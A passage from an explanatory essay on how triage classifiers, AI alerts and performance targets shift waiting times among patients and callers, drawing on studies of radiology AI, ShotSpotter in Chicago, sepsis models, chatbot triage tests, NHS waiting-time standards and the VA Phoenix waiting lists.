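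Thompson and one of those colleagues later helped to extend the model to everyone else. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, describe the extended version, which covers a department with several devices and several diseases. Their main example has one radiologist, who takes 30 minutes on average to read a brain scan. Some patients have one of three conditions:

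- a large vessel occlusion, which is a blockage in a major artery of the brain
- a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain
- a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding under the brain's tough outer covering

In the model, the researchers ranked the conditions in that order, with the blocked artery as the most time-critical. One device checks scans for blocked arteries and another checks for subdural bleeds, but none checks for subarachnoid bleeds. The researchers gave the devices the average accuracy of FDA-cleared products, so they catch 92% to 94% of their targets and wrongly flag roughly 7% to 9% of the other scans they check.

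There is no standard way to combine such devices, so the team tried two protocols. In the "priority" protocol, all flagged scans join a single fast queue in order of arrival. In the "hierarchical" protocol, scans flagged for a blocked artery go ahead of scans flagged for a subdural bleed. Both protocols put unflagged scans last. The team compared each protocol with reading scans in order of arrival, using formulas, including Cobham's, and 1,000 simulated runs of 10,000 patients each.

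With only the blocked-artery device in use, patients with blocked arteries had their scans read sooner and patients with subdural bleeds had theirs read later. Adding the second device fixed this, with little delay for the first group. But when the model also included patients with subarachnoid bleeds, those patients waited significantly longer than they would have without any devices. The choice of protocol made little difference to them, because it only changes the order among the flagged scans ahead of them. A hospital that checked only the first two conditions would miss this delay and conclude that everybody had gained.

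Cobham's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. With the team's inputs, a load of 0.8 and a radiologist who finishes each scan before starting another, everyone would wait about 120 minutes if scans were read in order of arrival. With both devices and the priority protocol, patients with blocked arteries or subdural bleeds would wait a little under 40 minutes, and those with subarachnoid bleeds about 140. The added wait of 20 minutes is much smaller than the reduction of 80 because the devices flag less than a quarter of the scans and the delay is spread over all the others. But the team had ranked subarachnoid bleeds as more urgent than subdural ones, and patients with subarachnoid bleeds would wait about 100 minutes longer than those with subdural bleeds.

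When the blocked-artery device was the only one in use and its false positive rate rose above about 20%, the patients it was meant to help began to lose their advantage, and the delay for subdural bleeds grew from under 15 minutes to about 50. This is another example of priority inflation. False positives from the subdural device, however, helped patients with subarachnoid bleeds, because both conditions show up on the same type of scan and a mistaken flag moved some of them forward. At a high enough error rate, their delay turned into a time saving. It would be strange to rely on this effect, since it made their place in the queue depend on errors by software designed to detect a different condition.

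The team had no clinical data to check the multi-device model, although an earlier version with one device agreed with real data. They chose a single radiologist partly because this shows the largest savings and delays to expect. The example is also not entirely realistic, because the subdural device's accuracy comes from products that look for any bleeding inside the skull, and these would presumably catch some subarachnoid bleeds too. The third condition is better read as a stand-in for any emergency that no device in the department looks for.

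### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Chicago's police dispatch system provides evidence from a real queue. SoundThinking's ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and lamp posts. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and estimates where they came from, a company employee checks the recording, and police dispatchers send officers to the spot. Chicago introduced it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Dispatchers put the alerts in Priority 1, the class for immediate threats to life, which already contained 43% of 911 calls.

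*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) measures how this affected people who called 911 about something else. The districts got the microphones at different times, so Topper and Ferrazares compared the change in each district with the change in districts that did not have them yet or never got them. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer and officers arrived 13% later. These calls were also 9% less likely to lead to an arrest.

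In their 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares estimated delays of about one minute for dispatch and nearly two for arrival, with calls about gunfire included. Even delays this short can matter, because these were the most urgent calls in the city. Some were requests for the police to support an ambulance crew, and Chicago paramedics are supposed to wait for the police if the scene could be dangerous. About 25 in every 1,000 calls led to an arrest, so a fall of 9% is roughly two fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

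The draft also contains good evidence that the alerts caused the delay by using up officers' time. The city had about 70 alerts a day, and each took around 20 minutes and an average of more than three officers. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, dispatch slowed by 27%, compared with 14% on better-staffed days. Between 7 am and 3 pm, when alerts were rare, the effect on arrival times was close to zero. Each additional alert in a district on a given day added about six seconds to the average dispatch time.

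City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) doubts that the alerts could matter so much, since the police received 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month and only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without a matching 911 call. That's a fair point, but delays in a busy queue grow faster than the workload. The draft's figures imply about six alerts a day per district on top of 73 Priority 1 calls, an increase of 8%. If the urgent class in the clinic has a load of 0.6 and grows by 8%, its average wait rises by 20%, from 22.5 to 27 minutes. This is close to Chicago's 22% partly by luck, because a police force doesn't work like a clinic with one doctor and an alert takes less time than many calls, but an effect of that size is plausible.

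The same calculation more than doubles the wait for the clinic's routine class, but the Chicago study found no increase that large. Responses to Priority 2 calls, where speed can still affect the outcome, did get significantly slower. For Priority 3 calls, which can wait, the draft found only suggestive evidence of a delay. Topper and Ferrazares point out that these calls already took 32 minutes on average, which makes a small change hard to detect. Dispatchers may also not follow static priority strictly. The study supports the claim that extra top-class work slows other cases, but it is weak evidence that the lowest class suffers most.

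Missing data may be part of the reason. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026), officers recorded their arrival time for only 49.3% of 6.5 million dispatched calls between 2017 and 2021. The sample sizes in the draft suggest that arrival times are missing most often for the lowest-priority calls, with about 63% missing for Priority 3 and 44% for Priority 1. Officers may also have become slightly less likely to record their arrival after the microphones were introduced. The dispatch times are complete, however, and dispatch slowed by about as much for calls with no recorded arrival as for the others. The 22% figure is therefore more reliable than the 13%.

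Chicago also opened new police support centres, with software for predicting crime, at around the same time, which could account for some of the effect. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for these centres. When they left out the ten districts that never had microphones, the estimates were still positive but no longer statistically significant, which they put down to losing about half the sample.

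### Turning the microphones off

Chicago ended its contract with SoundThinking in September 2024, which made it possible to test the effect of removing ShotSpotter. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. In police beats where the microphones had been installed, responses to Priority 1 calls that were not about gunshots became 4.2 minutes faster, about twice the improvement in other beats. The project left out gunshot calls because the police data did not always distinguish a ShotSpotter alert from a 911 call, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026).

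The company objected that the 4.2-minute figure came from comparing summer with winter. In SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, chief executive Ralph Clark notes that crime falls in Chicago's winter and that response times also improved by about two minutes in beats that never had microphones. The beats with microphones did not show a clearly larger improvement until December, three months after the shutdown. This is a strong objection, but Clark's prediction that an honest year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect has held up less well. The project's site now compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, and reports an improvement of 2.36 minutes in beats that had microphones and 1.10 minutes in the others.

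The remaining difference of about a minute and a quarter fits the earlier study, but it could have another cause. Violent crime also fell, and the beats with microphones had more of it to begin with, so the fall may have freed more officers there. Rob Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, told the city council, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. The staggered introduction of ShotSpotter is much better evidence than its shutdown.

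The alerts also helped people who were easy to overlook. The 2024 draft cites an estimate that only 12% of gunfire leads to a 911 call. Chicago alderman Peter Chico asked WTTW News, "What about when there are no calls?" Someone shot on an empty street at night is a low-visibility case because no call enters the queue.

The criminologist Eric Piza summarises an independent evaluation he led in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (2024). In Kansas City, alerts came 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident, according to SoundThinking's account of the research. In Chicago, officers answering alerts stopped their cars more often and closer to the reported gunfire than officers answering 911 calls, the Office of Justice Programs reports. Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024) adds that ShotSpotter helped police find victims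 and recover evidence, but did not reduce gun crime or lead to more arrests or convictions for it.

Even the gain in speed is uncertain. South Side Weekly describes a study, co-written by Piza, in which Chicago officers reached non-fatal shootings and reports of shots only about ten seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call. Piza told the Weekly that logged arrival times are not always accurate, because some officers mark themselves as present before they reach an active shooting.

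The largest benefit claimed for the system is saved lives. SoundThinking cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab analysis, published as a newspaper opinion piece, that found a roughly three-in-four chance that the system saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims, which is consistent with the Crime Lab's estimate because that estimate concerns how many victims survive. If the estimate is right, it might justify a delay of a minute or two for other callers. Chicago could not have properly weighed the benefit against the delay when it bought the system, because nobody had measured the delay.

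The city could also have chosen a different class for the alerts. Durham, North Carolina, puts all reports of gunshots in the second priority level, along with household alarms. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that the alerts increased deployments at that level by only about 2%, while the median response time to 911 calls about gunshots fell by 1.2 minutes in the pilot area relative to the rest of the city. A lower class protects the most urgent callers, but the extra work can still delay everyone at that level and below. The alternative is to add capacity. By a rough calculation in the 2024 draft, Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to offset the delay in arrivals.

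## Urgent cases ranked low by mistake

The clinic's nurse put a third of the patients in the urgent class, but the share who were actually urgent may have been smaller. Suppose ten in every 100 are urgent and she catches nine of them. Her urgent class of 33 then also contains 24 patients who aren't urgent, and the tenth urgent patient is among the 67 she classed as routine.

The nine patients she caught wait 12.9 minutes on average. The one she missed can expect to wait 128.6 minutes, like everyone else in the routine class, because the queue rule uses only the label. Together the ten average 24 minutes, compared with 90 in arrival order, a large improvement that a manager would be right to report. But the missed patient waits 39 minutes longer than they would have without triage, and at about 130 patients a day, this happens to roughly one person a day.

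False positives cause most of those 39 minutes. If the nurse still missed one urgent patient in ten but upgraded nobody by mistake, the missed patient would wait 98 minutes, only eight more than if patients were seen in arrival order.

False positives also limit the benefit of caution. Suppose the nurse, worried about the patients she misses, marks twice as many patients as urgent and now catches 95% of the urgent cases. Because of priority inflation, the average wait for urgent patients rises from 24 minutes to 33, and the few she still misses wait 225 minutes.

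### A million simulated chest X-rays

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in a simulation of a radiology department at a university hospital in Hamburg. They used the timing of 1,408 real examinations to model how quickly chest X-rays arrived and radiologists reported them. An expert checked another 600 reports to estimate how common each of eight findings was. Two radiologists ranked the findings by urgency and put pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around the lung) first. It appeared in about 4% of the X-rays.

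The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays. A neural network checked each X-ray for the eight findings, and the program used the results to place it in the worklist. The network is now outdated, and its training images came mainly from outpatients, while most of the hospital's patients were inpatients. Its error rates matter here only as inputs to the simulated queue.

The researchers compared five arrangements:

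- arrival order
- a setting with few false alarms, which wrongly flagged 5% of X-rays for each finding and missed 18% of pneumothoraces
- a sensitive setting, which missed only 5% of each finding but wrongly flagged 20% of the other X-rays for pneumothorax, and 78% for foreign objects
- the setting with few false alarms plus a waiting-time ceiling, which moved any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long
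- a perfect classifier

The table gives the time from X-ray to finished report for patients with a pneumothorax, in minutes.

| Arrangement | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 80.1 | 890 |
| Few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| Sensitive | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| Few false alarms, with ceiling | 38.5 | 979 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 |

When the classifier raised few false alarms, the average wait fell by more than half, but the longest wait grew by almost five hours. A perfect classifier would have cut the longest wait to 320 minutes, so the classifier's mistakes caused the increase.

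The sensitive setting missed far fewer cases but didn't shorten the longest wait. It still missed 5% of the roughly 38,000 simulated pneumothoraces, or about 1,900 patients, any of whom could have the longest wait. The extra false alarms also put more X-rays ahead of them, as they did in the clinic. Chance matters too, because a maximum depends on a single patient, so the gap between 1,178 and 1,293 minutes deserves little weight. A figure such as the wait that 1% of patients exceed would have been steadier.

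The ceiling took more than three hours off the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average. The longest wait for pneumothorax was still 979 minutes, an hour and a half longer than in arrival order, so Baltruschat and colleagues overstated the result when they concluded that the ceiling solved the problem and brought that wait back to the current standard. For the other seven findings, the longest waits with the ceiling were between 1,279 and 1,357 minutes, compared with 902 to 932 in arrival order. A likely reason is that many X-rays reach the ceiling at about the same time during a backlog and then have to wait for one another.

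Better classification would not have prevented every long wait. Even with the perfect classifier, the longest wait was 1,361 minutes for a partly collapsed lung and 2,087 minutes for a normal X-ray, because the hospital's ranking put these patients low.

The simulated radiologist also cleared the list every 24 hours, so a backlog could never build up over weeks. In a department that never clears its list, a missed pneumothorax could wait much longer than in the simulation.

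### Adjusting the order for known errors

A hospital that knows roughly how often its classifier is wrong can account for those errors in its queue rule. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) give such a rule in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, using the example of people who review posts on a social media platform. The rule uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often cases from each true class end up in each predicted class.

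The simplest approach takes the labels at face value and treats every flagged case as urgent. The three researchers instead give each predicted class the average urgency of the cases that are really in it. Let pₖ be the share of arrivals that truly belong to class k, and let qₖₗ be the chance that the classifier puts such a case in predicted class l. Among the cases predicted to be in class l, the share that truly belong to class k is

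wₖₗ = pₖqₖₗ / (p₁q₁ₗ + p₂q₂ₗ + …).

The rule assumes that each extra minute of delay does more harm than the last. In a simple version, the harm from the next minute is cₖ times the minutes already waited, where cₖ is larger for more urgent classes. The priority of predicted class l is then

μₗ × (w₁ₗc₁ + w₂ₗc₂ + …) × aₗ,

where aₗ is how long its oldest case has waited and μₗ is the rate at which the server gets through cases of that kind. The scheduler serves the oldest case in whichever class has the highest priority.

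In the clinic, all consultations take equally long on average, so μₗ makes no difference. Suppose delay is ten times as harmful for an urgent patient as for a routine one who has waited equally long. The flagged class has nine urgent patients and 24 routine ones, so its average weight is (9 × 10 + 24 × 1) / 33, or 3.45. The unflagged class has one urgent patient and 66 routine ones, so its average weight is (1 × 10 + 66 × 1) / 67, or 1.13. A flagged patient therefore gets about three times the weight of an unflagged one, rather than ten times.

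Suppose the longest-waiting flagged patient has been there for 20 minutes. If the scheduler treated every label as correct, an unflagged patient would go first only after waiting 200 minutes. Under the corrected rule, this happens after 61 minutes. An urgent patient who was missed is therefore seen sooner, even though nobody knows who she is, but some correctly flagged patients have to wait for routine patients who arrived an hour earlier.

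The correction depends on the classifier's quality. If the flags were random, both classes would have the same weight and the clinic would see everyone in arrival order. If the flags were perfect, the factor would return to ten.

The effect of errors on the best policy can be harder to predict. In the researchers' two-class example, harmful posts take twice as long to review as benign ones, and delaying them is counted as ten times as harmful. As the classifier misfiles more harmful posts as benign, the best amount of work to leave waiting in the "benign" line first shrinks, because the line now contains more harmful posts. It starts to grow again once about one harmful post in ten is misfiled, as more of the work moves into this line from the other.

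Lee, Namkoong and Zeng proved that, as the load approaches 1, no other rule with the same information has a lower total cost of delay. In a simulation built from real online comments, the rule also did better than the best of 672 versions of a scheduler trained through trial and error by deep reinforcement learning. Both results concern a single server, and the proof assumes known error rates and costs of delay.

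In medicine, the hard part is knowing the error rates. The researchers warn that estimates from past cases can be biased if people reviewed most of the cases used. An emergency department would have this problem with patients who gave up and went home. If some of them were missed emergencies, the miss rate would look too low and the unflagged line would get too little weight. The matrix also averages over all patients, so it understates the risk for groups that the classifier misses more often.

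A hospital can study the effect of a classifier's errors before buying or training one. *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (Smet, 2025) describes how to generate artificial predictions with chosen error rates and feed them into the program that makes the decisions. Smet also tested a shortcut that estimates the damage from each error separately and adds it up. The shortcut worked well for some problems but less well when errors affected each other. Errors in a queue do affect each other, so simulating the whole queue is safer.

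### How often nurses miss urgent patients

Catching 90% of urgent patients is better than the 65.9% that nurses managed in the Californian hospitals described earlier. If the clinic's nurse also caught 65.9%, and the group she ranked as urgent stayed the same size, urgent patients would wait 52 minutes on average, and about a third of them would wait 129 minutes.

By Sax and colleagues' measure, nurses assigned the wrong level at 32.2% of visits, and nearly all of these errors were over-triage. Among patients who needed a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, nurses placed 60.9% below level I. Most of them were in level II and so still near the front of the queue. The more worrying group is the 14.1%, about 4,000 people, whom nurses placed in levels III to V. The data also included stroke patients in level IV who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients in level III with septic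 shock who needed a ventilator.

Some of the errors look preventable. Patients taking insulin or sulfonylureas, another type of diabetes drug, had a 30% higher risk of under-triage, and many under-triaged patients needed concentrated glucose. Sax and colleagues suggest alerting the nurse when the record shows one of these drugs. They also found that under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals, so a single human baseline would obscure large differences between them.

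This baseline also judges nurses harshly, because it counts as errors some cases in which the patient got worse only after triage. Software would miss some of those patients too, so a fair comparison requires testing nurses and software on the same patients. About two thirds of the under-triaged visits may have had little clinical importance.

### Sepsis alerts

Delay is especially dangerous in sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, to score patients from 0 to 100 and alert staff to those at risk. A patient with a low score can wait longer for attention, even though the model does not order a queue.

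Researchers often summarise the performance of such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

The original model did badly in an influential 2021 validation by Wong and colleagues. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, its AUC was 0.63, it caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier studies.

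In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust with their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version beat the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, while 95 were using the new version.

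The improvement is real, but the AUC gives little idea of how many patients the new version misses. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and missed 40%. Even then, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's higher threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

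The results also depend on what counts as a success. The AUCs above count a case as detected if the model's score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. But a scheduler deciding whom to see now has only the current score. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity at the same thresholds fell to between 25% and 44%.

Some patients had no usable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the study. The reported miss rates don't include these cases.

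### Chatbots before the waiting room

Before contacting a hospital, many people now ask a chatbot whether they need care. If it wrongly advises someone to stay at home, that person never joins the queue, and waiting-time figures don't include the delay.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the tool recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate trip to the emergency department. Those 64 responses came from just four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the tool made no such errors in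 128 responses.

The researchers concluded that the AI system performed poorly when the danger came from how an illness was likely to progress. In one asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test had forced the tool to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. They gave the same four emergencies to six other models. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time, always on the asthma case without test results. When they answered patient-style messages in their own words, the rate was 50%, but all the answers counted as errors recommended getting care that same day,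 which the graders put in the 24-to-48-hour category. But on a different asthma case, three models that usually picked the wrong letter recommended emergency care every time when they could answer freely.

This is a strong objection to using 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. It is a weaker defence of their judgement about asthma, because other models also made mistakes on one of the original asthma cases.

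The rates in mental health are lower. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. They often noted that the person was deteriorating but chose a lower level because there was no suicidal intent or violence. Their stated confidence was high in all 23 errors, so sending only uncertain cases to a human would have caught none of them. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, which covers all levels of urgency, under-triage ranged from 10% for ChatGPT to 22% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

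In the psychiatric test, 97% of the errors rated a case as too urgent. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* similarly concludes that ChatGPT may be effective at identifying emergencies but that most versions are unreliable for less serious problems. Over-triage is safer for the person asking, but if many users follow such advice, emergency departments get more patients who could have stayed at home.

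### Nurses with AI support, and the limits of the AUC

The results look better when software advises a nurse. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool used in several emergency departments. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. This is more useful evidence than a test on written cases because it concerns nurses' decisions about real patients. However, faster flow overall doesn't show how long the patients whom nurses still missed had to wait. The author list of *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of AI triage, shows that some of Taylor's collaborators also work for the company Danaher Diagnostics, so an independent replication would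 be valuable.

A meta-analysis by Ashour (2026) pooled four studies of AI triage for adults and found an average AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. In four studies that compared AI-assisted models with conventional triage, the AI-assisted models had AUCs 0.065 to 0.12 higher. Ashour estimated that this could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits.

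That would probably be worthwhile, because even at the top of both ranges, moving 158 more patients in every 10,000 to the clinic's urgent class would add less than three minutes to the routine wait. But these are projections from assumed error rates, and no hospital has observed them. Ashour stresses that a high AUC does not establish that a model beats conventional triage at the threshold a hospital would use, or that patients do better. Many of the studies also lacked external validation and reported too little about whether predicted risks matched actual risks.

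An AUC can also hide how low a model ranks the urgent patients it misses. Suppose two models each rank 100 patients, ten of them urgent. One model puts nine urgent patients at the top and the tenth at the bottom. The other puts nine routine patients at the top, followed by all ten urgent ones. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but the second model ranks no urgent patient lower than 19th.

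## What performance figures leave out

A waiting-time figure can hide a badly placed patient just as an AUC can. Suppose a clinic has seen ten patients, each after a one-day wait, and an eleventh has been waiting for 200 days. The mean completed wait, which covers only patients already seen, is one day. The mean open wait, which covers those still in line, is 200 days. Both figures are correct, but a manager who gets only the first has no reason to suspect a problem.

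### Why the longest waiter becomes a liability

Seeing the eleventh patient now is the right thing to do, but it would raise the clinic's mean completed wait that month from one day to 19. The mean would stay at one day if the clinic left her in line and saw another newcomer after a day instead.

Many services measure the share of patients seen within a time limit. Suppose a clinic gets a point for each patient it sees within 30 days and nothing for anyone seen later. Once a patient has waited longer than that, seeing her earns nothing, so the clinic scores highest if it sees her only when nobody still within the limit is waiting. In a busy clinic that may never happen, and she could wait indefinitely, however ill she is.

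Seeing newcomers first is harsher than static priority on a patient who has already waited a long time, because her wait now lowers her priority. Kleinrock's conservation law still applies, so this order only moves the waiting to patients whom the performance figure doesn't cover.

### England's 18-week standards

English hospitals worked under targets of this kind for years. Patients there have a right to start non-urgent treatment under a consultant within 18 weeks of referral. A board paper from NHS England (2015) lists the three standards that measured this:

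- 90% of patients admitted to hospital for treatment had waited less than 18 weeks
- 95% of patients treated without admission had waited less than 18 weeks
- 92% of patients still waiting had waited less than 18 weeks so far

The first two standards measure completed waits, and the third, added in 2012, measures waits still in progress. These standards can conflict. Suppose a hospital admits 200 patients a month and has 500 on its list, 60 of whom have waited more than 18 weeks, and another 25 pass that point each month. The hospital can admit at most 20 of these long waiters a month and still meet the 90% standard, so their number grows by five a month. If it admits all 60 in one month, only 70% of that month's admissions are within 18 weeks, far below the 90% standard. But if 200 new referrals arrive and 25 more patients pass 18 weeks that month, the share of people on the list who are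 within the limit rises from 88% to 95%, and the hospital meets the third standard.

In *Making waiting time standards work for patients* (2015), NHS England's medical director, Bruce Keogh, told its chief executive that hospitals in effect got "a black mark" for treating anyone who had waited more than 18 weeks. The number of people waiting longer than that had fallen by almost 100,000 in the year after the open standard was announced. NHS England had temporarily suspended the two completed-wait standards so that hospitals could treat more patients with long waits. Full Fact's *NHS waiting times* notes that the government said in advance that this would make hospitals miss the target.

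The suspension seems to have worked as intended. According to The King's Fund's *NHS waiting times all change*, between June 2014 and May 2015 hospitals treated 25% more admitted patients who had waited over 26 weeks than in the year before, and 50% more long-waiting patients who did not need admission. Some of that increase may only reflect that more people were waiting a long time than at any point in over a decade.

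In June 2015, NHS England's *Changes to the Referral to Treatment (RTT) operational standards and reporting arrangements* (2015) abolished both standards for completed waits, leaving the standard for patients still waiting as the only measure of the 18-week right. A supporter of the change argued in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2015) that it would make waiting-list management less likely to interfere with doctors' decisions about priority.

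The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *18 week waits* points out that the old targets protected urgent patients, because nine in ten admissions had to be people who had not waited long, which always left plenty of room for urgent newcomers. A hospital that is close to failing the open standard has a reason to fill those places with long waiters instead. The article calls this unsafe and also futile, because treating the same patients in a different order cannot stop a list from growing. It favours agreeing a maximum size for each list.

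The open standard has gaps too, because it counts a 19-week wait and a 90-week wait as the same failure. The hospital with 500 people on its list could leave 40 of them there indefinitely and still pass. A hospital can also improve its figure by taking names off the list. NHS England evidently saw this risk, because it announced in its letter that it would start collecting the number of "validation removals", the patients whom hospitals take off the list after checking their records.

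### Follow-up patients in Bristol

Even a perfect record of open waits does not help people the target leaves out. In the early 2000s, English hospitals had a target for how soon new outpatients got a first appointment but none for follow-up appointments. Richard Harrad, clinical director of Bristol Eye Hospital, told a committee of MPs that the hospital had met the target "at the expense of cancellation and delay of follow-up appointments", according to BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003). The hospital was cancelling more than 1,000 appointments a month.

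Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reports the MPs' finding that 25 people went blind or lost some of their sight as a result. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), who studied the effects of health service targets, add that this number covers two years, comes from the hospital's clinical incident forms and is probably too low. The forms cannot show how many of the 25 would have kept their sight with prompt appointments. But these patients had a known eye condition, while some of the new patients who took their places may not have needed treatment.

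The press then exaggerated the harm. In a debate recorded by Hansard (2004), the committee's chairman apologised to the hospital's medical director because the number had grown from tens to hundreds, and to thousands by the time *The Sun* reported it. Published figures have been slow to cover follow-up delays. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists has called for more detailed data on these delays to be published, as in Wales, to help prevent avoidable blindness.

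### The eight-minute ambulance target

Ambulance services in England had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002, this target strongly affected each service's public star rating, and chief executives could lose their jobs if their service was rated zero. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) counted how many of the 31 or 32 services met each of four standards.

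| Standard | 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | 13 | 13 | 7 |

Services improved most where the ratings put the most pressure on them. The third standard did not count toward the ratings. The fourth counted slightly until it lapsed for six months in 2004, and performance got worse during that time. This matters because Category B calls were serious, though not immediately life-threatening, but the table does not show whether any of these patients were harmed.

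Most of the improvement for category A calls was real. When Hamblin and colleagues at the health inspectorate examined response times, they expected the number of calls to decline gradually with each extra minute. In some services, it instead spiked at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. Staff in about a third of services had "corrected" times by hand, but the inspectorate estimated that this improved a service's figure by at most 6%, compared with real gains of up to 20%. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland set the same target without the public ratings, and reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. This evidence suggests that weak targets lead to slower ambulance responses, even if they might reduce cheating.

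The fixed threshold caused a different problem, because crews that missed the eight-minute target got no credit for arriving after nine minutes instead of 13, even though each minute matters on both sides of the threshold. Bevan and Hamblin cite a Scottish study of cardiac arrests in which ambulances arrived within 14 minutes and 6% of the patients survived to leave hospital. Reaching all of them within eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. Staff told inspectors that saving a patient after 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. Some also alleged that services had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time.

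Services also disagreed widely about which calls belonged in category A, and Bevan and Hood report that the share of calls placed there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. By 2015, the categories had different names, but Keogh found that dispatchers in a hurry were still putting many non-urgent calls into an eight-minute category called Red 2. This priority inflation left fewer ambulances for the most urgent calls. In a pilot in south-west England, staff took up to 120 more seconds to assess each call before assigning a category. They resolved more calls by telephone, which freed vehicles for urgent ones.

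The 2017 redesign followed from this. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that the review team chose to build new targets around patients' needs instead of trying to raise the percentage who met the old ones. For the most urgent calls, the clock now runs until the right vehicle arrives, and the target is an average instead of a share, so every minute saved improves a service's result, even on a call it will reach late. An average can still hide one very long wait among many short ones, as the clinic's did.

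### The Phoenix waiting lists

Wait-time figures can also leave out delays that occur before the count begins. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, counted new patients' waits from the day a clerk created an appointment or put them on an electronic waiting list. The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report on the Phoenix hospital, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), checked a sample of 226 first appointments in primary care. The official average wait was 24 days, but the investigators found that the actual average was 115 days, mostly because of delays before a clerk created the appointment. At least a quarter of these patients had received some other care at the hospital in the meantime, for example in the emergency department.

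The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), found about 1,400 veterans on the electronic waiting list and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. About 1,800 of these were on a computer-generated list of newly enrolled patients that the scheduling department did not use. Others were recorded only on printed screenshots, which staff kept in their desks for days or weeks. Staff destroyed the printouts after entering the names, so investigators could not check whether everyone got an appointment.

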